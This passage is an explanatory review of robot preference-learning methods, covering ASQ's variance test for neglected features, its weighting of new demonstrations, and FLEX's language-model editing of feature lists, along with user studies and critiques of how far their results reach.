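A variance means little without a standard for comparison. The researchers therefore simulated demonstrators who attended to every possible combination of features, and recorded the typical variance of each feature with and without attention. They fitted a chi-squared distribution to each set of results. The probability that the neglected features are exactly those in a set H is then

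P(H | variances) ∝ P(H) × Π P(σᵢ² | neglected or attended, according to H)

Suppose the variance of the laptop distance is typically 20 square centimetres when demonstrators attend to it and 100 when they neglect it. If ten demonstrations have a variance of 60, the evidence favours neglect by about 35 to 1. A variance of 40 would leave the odds about even.

The formula multiplies a separate term for each feature. If the prior P(H) does too, the robot can judge each feature on its own, so this search takes k comparisons for k features. The paper instead describes the search as exponential in the number of features, because k features form 2ᵏ possible sets.

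High variance is also normal for features that nobody cares about, such as the distance to an apple. To avoid pointless questions, GPT-5.2 first removes features that a "typical human" would not consider necessary for the task, with instructions to reject any whose importance is unclear. A robot using this filter would probably never ask the second owner of the glass mug about material, because most people don't treat a glass mug as a different kind of object.

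The variance test also fails when a feature never varies. In the original demonstrations, the robot always took a red mug from the right, so "red" and "right" both have a variance of zero. ASQ would therefore treat both as features the user had attended to carefully and taught well, even though the paper's introduction lists features that stay constant in training as one cause of ambiguity.

### Weighting old and new demonstrations

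Once ASQ has found a neglected feature, the robot names it and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. The learner then assumes different levels of care for the two sets:

| Demonstrations | Care over the laptop distance | Care over other features |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Low | High |
| New | High | Low |

Both sets share the same reward weights θ, and the learner chooses θ to minimise

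−Σ log P(τ | θ, β_original) − Σ log P(τ | θ, β_new)

where the first sum covers the original demonstrations, the second covers the new ones, and each β lists the assumed care over every feature.

For example, suppose the user gives the laptop and an upright cup a weight of 2 each, but attended only to the cup in ten demonstrations and only to the laptop in three new ones. A learner that pooled all 13 and assumed equal care would, very roughly, average the two patterns, giving the cup a weight of about 2 × 10/13, or 1.5, and the laptop about 2 × 3/13, or 0.5. With the assumptions in the table, the learner takes the cup's weight from the original demonstrations and the laptop's from the new ones, and recovers 2 for both.

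In simulation, a seven-jointed arm carried coffee past a laptop and a person. The simulated user gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four relevant features, then up to five more that focused on whatever the robot named. With one neglected feature, ASQ recovered the reward better than asking about random features did. The benefit varied more with two neglected features. When the neglected feature was height above the table, the reward started high because attending to the other three features also happened to produce good heights. GPT-5.2's filter kept ASQ effective after the researchers added four irrelevant objects.

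The simulated user followed each request perfectly, attending only to the named feature. The weighting is based on the same assumption, so the simulations could not show what happens when a person interprets the request differently.

### Where the gain came from in the robot study

Twelve people then guided a physical Franka arm by hand. The researchers told them that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. Each participant taught the robot under three conditions. The robot only asked for a demonstration in one, first showed the path it would take in another, and named the neglected feature in the third. The researchers supplied the feature, so it was always correct. Participants gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features in every condition, or 216 in total.

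The researchers added these demonstrations to a fixed original set and measured the change in reward on a scale where 0 and 1 are the worst and best test trajectories. Their main comparison used ASQ's weighting only when the robot had named the feature, because otherwise the learner couldn't know what participants were focusing on. They also tried equal weighting in that condition:

| What the robot did before the demonstrations | Weighting | Change in reward |
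|---|---|---|
| Asked, without guidance | Equal | −0.018 |
| Showed its planned path | Equal | −0.016 |
| Named the neglected feature | ASQ's | +0.021 |
| Named the neglected feature | Equal | −0.017 |

The explanation condition was significantly better than both others (p < 0.001), but the gain of 0.021 was only about 2% of the scale. With equal weighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation were no more useful than the rest. When the researchers applied ASQ's weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (all p ≥ 0.183), though the trend still favoured explanations.

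Most of the measured gain therefore came from how the learner used the demonstrations. The claim in the paper's introduction that explanations led people to give more informative demonstrations is too strong. Explanations may still have helped a little, since 12 participants are too few to rule out a small effect. Explanations also give the learner a reason to assume that the new demonstrations concern the named feature.

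ASQ's weighting combines two changes, and the study did not separate them. The first reduces the influence of the original demonstrations on the neglected feature, which requires only the robot's diagnosis. The second assumes that the new demonstrations focus on that feature, so the robot must ask for them. If the first change produces most of the gain, the robot could get much of the benefit without explaining anything. Testing each change alone on the same 216 demonstrations would show how much each contributes.

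Given the explanations, participants mostly reported emphasising the named feature, and their behaviour on the other features became more variable. For example, when the neglected feature was the distance from the person, the standard deviation of the laptop feature was more than three times as large as without guidance. The instructions probably contributed to this variability, because the researchers had asked for demonstrations focused on "just what the robot doesn't understand". Focusing less on the other features does no harm if the learner expects it, but it may explain why equally weighted demonstrations made the reward slightly worse.

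People also couldn't tell from a feature's name what to do about it. On average, they stayed only slightly farther from the named object than in the other conditions, and they differed more from one another. Some took "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer, while others stayed as far away as they could.

Participants rated their workload 25.6 out of 100 with explanations, 28.1 without guidance and 28.3 after watching the robot, but these differences were not significant. Five people preferred explanations, five preferred seeing the robot's path and two preferred no guidance. One who preferred seeing the path found it easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory" than to start from a description.

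Participants knew that all four features mattered, so the study tested inattention but not indifference. An owner who didn't care about the laptop might still avoid it in her demonstrations if asked to focus on it, and the robot would then learn a preference she doesn't have. The researchers suggest asking first whether the feature matters and requesting demonstrations only if it does. DFA already asks the user this about each concept.

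### Choosing between two paths

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu replaced the extra demonstrations with questions in which the robot shows two paths and the user picks the better one. Before the first question, the robot keeps what the demonstrations showed about well-taught features, discards what they suggested about neglected ones, and sets the weights of irrelevant ones close to zero. It then selects the pair of paths whose comparison should most reduce its remaining uncertainty. Those paths will usually differ in a neglected feature. In simulation, this starting point improved the reward by an average of 13.0% after five questions, compared with a robot that relied on the demonstrations equally for every feature.

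Twelve people tried four versions, which differed in whether they used the new starting point and whether they included a sentence naming the neglected feature. Both additions significantly improved the learned reward, and the combination worked best. But the versions with the sentence again also changed the learner, which now assumed that people answered based only on the named feature. That assumption also affects which paths the robot shows. The study therefore can't separate the sentence's effect on the learned reward from that of the new assumption.

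The sentence did make the task easier for people, whose workload ratings fell from about 25 to about 17 out of 100, although their rankings of the four versions did not differ significantly. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. The learner also can't determine this trade-off from answers about a single feature. In simulations with one neglected feature, the reward first improved and then declined as the questions continued. The weight of the named feature kept growing, and because the method limits the overall size of the weights, the others shrank.

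Merker and colleagues also compared these workload ratings with those from the earlier robot study. Choosing between paths was much less physically demanding (3.8 compared with 31.7), as expected, since people clicked a button instead of moving an arm. The difference in overall workload was not significant.

### How FLEX edits a list of features

ASQ's questions can cover only features already on the robot's list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* introduced FLEX in October 2026. In FLEX, the user watches the robot and types a correction, and a language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) edits the list. The model can add a feature, generalise one or mask one, and it evaluates these edits in that order.

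Suppose a robot is carrying coffee and its list includes the distance to a bowl, which doesn't matter. The user types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX then proceeds as follows:

1. **Add.** The model checks whether the existing features already cover the correction. They don't, so it adds the distance to the laptop and writes code to calculate it.
2. **Generalise.** The model infers a purpose, such as protecting electronics from spills. It then replaces the laptop feature with one that covers every object whose description includes "electronic".
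3. **Mask.** The model considers each feature in turn and removes the distance to the bowl.

FLEX uses the user's sentence only to decide which features matter. It then learns their weights from demonstrations, using the noisily rational model. If the user typed "Stay even further away from the laptop", the word "further" would have no effect on the weights.

The code in step 1 can affect behaviour in ways the user would not expect. The researchers gave the model an example to follow, which scores closeness at each moment as

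closeness = average over matching objects of max(0, 0.4 − distance)

with distances in metres. If the cup passes 0.1 metres from a laptop and there are no other electronics, the closeness is 0.3. If someone then puts a phone at the far end of the table, the phone contributes zero and the average falls to 0.15. With the weights unchanged, the robot's penalty for passing close to the laptop would be halved. Adding up the scores, or taking the highest, would avoid this.

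### Seven kinds of error in the feature list

The researchers first tested FLEX in a simulated grid world with seven scenarios, each requiring a different combination of edits. In one scenario, the robot listed the goal, a stove and a fridge, and the correction was "Don't burn yourself on the stove." The right response was to generalise the stove to all heat sources and mask the fridge.

They compared FLEX with ALGAE, which only adds features, and with a method that starts from a long list and only masks. In a fourth method, the language model rewrote the whole list in one step. The table gives the average reward of the resulting behaviour, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

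| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | Only masks | Rewrites in one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

FLEX had the highest score or tied for it in every row, partly because the researchers built the scenarios around its three edits. A method limited to one of those edits was bound to do poorly in most rows. The comparison with the one-step rewrite, which could make any edit, is fairer. The one-step rewrite did nearly as well as FLEX when features had to be both added and masked, but badly when the list needed only one new feature. The researchers did not test FLEX with just one edit removed, which would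 have been the most direct way to show that all three are necessary.

In a separate test of 105 trials, the model made the wrong decision 8.6% of the time when adding, 5.7% when generalising and 3.8% when masking. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would produce at least one wrong edit. Some wrong edits would be harmless, and the user could correct others later.

### Five corrections in a row

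The next test was closer to everyday use, because each correction changed the list that the robot took into the next scene. In the coffee version, the user wants to protect electronics throughout but begins by mistakenly thinking that the bowl matters:

| Stage | Scene | Example correction | Edit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A bowl | "Go near the bowl" | Add the bowl |
| 2 | A laptop appears | "Don't spill on my laptop" | Add the laptop |
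| 3 | The bowl is beside the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now" | Mask the bowl |
| 4 | A phone is beside the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop" | None |
| 5 | Only the phone remains | "Don't spill on my phone too" | Generalise to electronics |

The researchers also had the robot carry a candle past flammable objects and a bowling ball past fragile ones. They tested the list from every stage on all five scenes to check for forgetting and generalisation. FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept it. The other methods got worse as corrections accumulated because they collected irrelevant features and fitted the latest scene too closely.

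In stage 4, the robot correctly avoids the phone, but only because the phone is beside the laptop. Similarly, a robot with the weights (0, 2) takes the red mug only because the mug is on the right. The user sees nothing wrong until someone removes the laptop.

The correction in stage 2 is almost identical to the one in the worked example, but here the expected edit only adds the laptop, whereas in the worked example the model also generalised the correction and masked the bowl. The wording alone doesn't determine how far to generalise. FLEX builds on work on intent by Amin and colleagues, who suggest that a robot could ask the user when it is uncertain about this, but FLEX doesn't include such a step.

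### What participants could tell the robot

Twelve people used FLEX, ALGAE and the masking method, with a different one of the three tasks for each method. They watched a simulated arm because some of the other methods produced erratic movements that could have been dangerous on a real arm. In every stage they typed a correction, and the robot updated its reward.

Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for performing the task, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended changes. They rated it significantly higher than the masking method only for understanding their intent. FLEX also had the highest average ratings for ease of use and collaboration, but those differences were not significant.

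To test whether the corrections would also work with a physical arm, the researchers later combined them with demonstrations that experts had recorded on one. The learning ran offline, so participants never corrected the physical robot or saw what it had learned. FLEX recovered the assigned reward by the end of the sequences, which suggests that it can handle corrections as people actually phrase them.

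The participants had much more help than a robot's owner would. The researchers told them which preference to teach and showed them the ideal path beside the robot's current one, so they only had to describe the difference. In the ASQ study, people who saw only the robot's path often misidentified the neglected feature, even though they knew all four objectives. FLEX might therefore get less accurate corrections in a home.

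The assigned preferences also matched common sense, but FLEX fails on personal or counterintuitive ones. Suppose the user worries about her laptop but has a waterproof phone. If the model generalises "laptop" to "electronics", her robot will take needless detours around the phone. None of the three edits narrows a feature, so to fix the mistake the model would have to add the laptop again and mask electronics. But it might treat the laptop as already covered by "electronics" and add nothing.

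### Whether the robot or the user finds the fault

With ASQ, the robot looks for the fault before anything goes wrong. It can detect that a user's distance from the laptop varied across ten demonstrations, which she might not have noticed herself. FLEX requires the user to see a problem and describe it, but it lets her mention something the robot had no feature for.

| Situation | ASQ | FLEX |
|---|---|---|
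| The user neglected a feature on the robot's list | The robot can detect it | The user must notice its effect |
| The relevant feature is not on the list | The robot cannot ask about it | The user can name it |
| An irrelevant cue was constant in training | The cue looks well taught | The user sees no error until the cue changes |
| The preference is unusual | The language model may filter it out | The user can state it, but the model may generalise it wrongly |

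The two methods could be combined, with a typed correction adding the missing feature and the variance test then checking whether the robot had learned it properly from the demonstrations. Neither method would reveal that the robot had learned "right" instead of "red" while the mugs stayed in the same places. To reveal this error, the robot would have to show the user what it would do with the mugs swapped, as DFA does for the concepts on its list.

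The second owner of the glass mug would do better with FLEX than with ASQ if the object's description included its material. She could type "Leave the glass one, that's a cup", and the model could add a feature for glass. But the model might then infer that the robot should avoid everything fragile, including her ceramic mugs.
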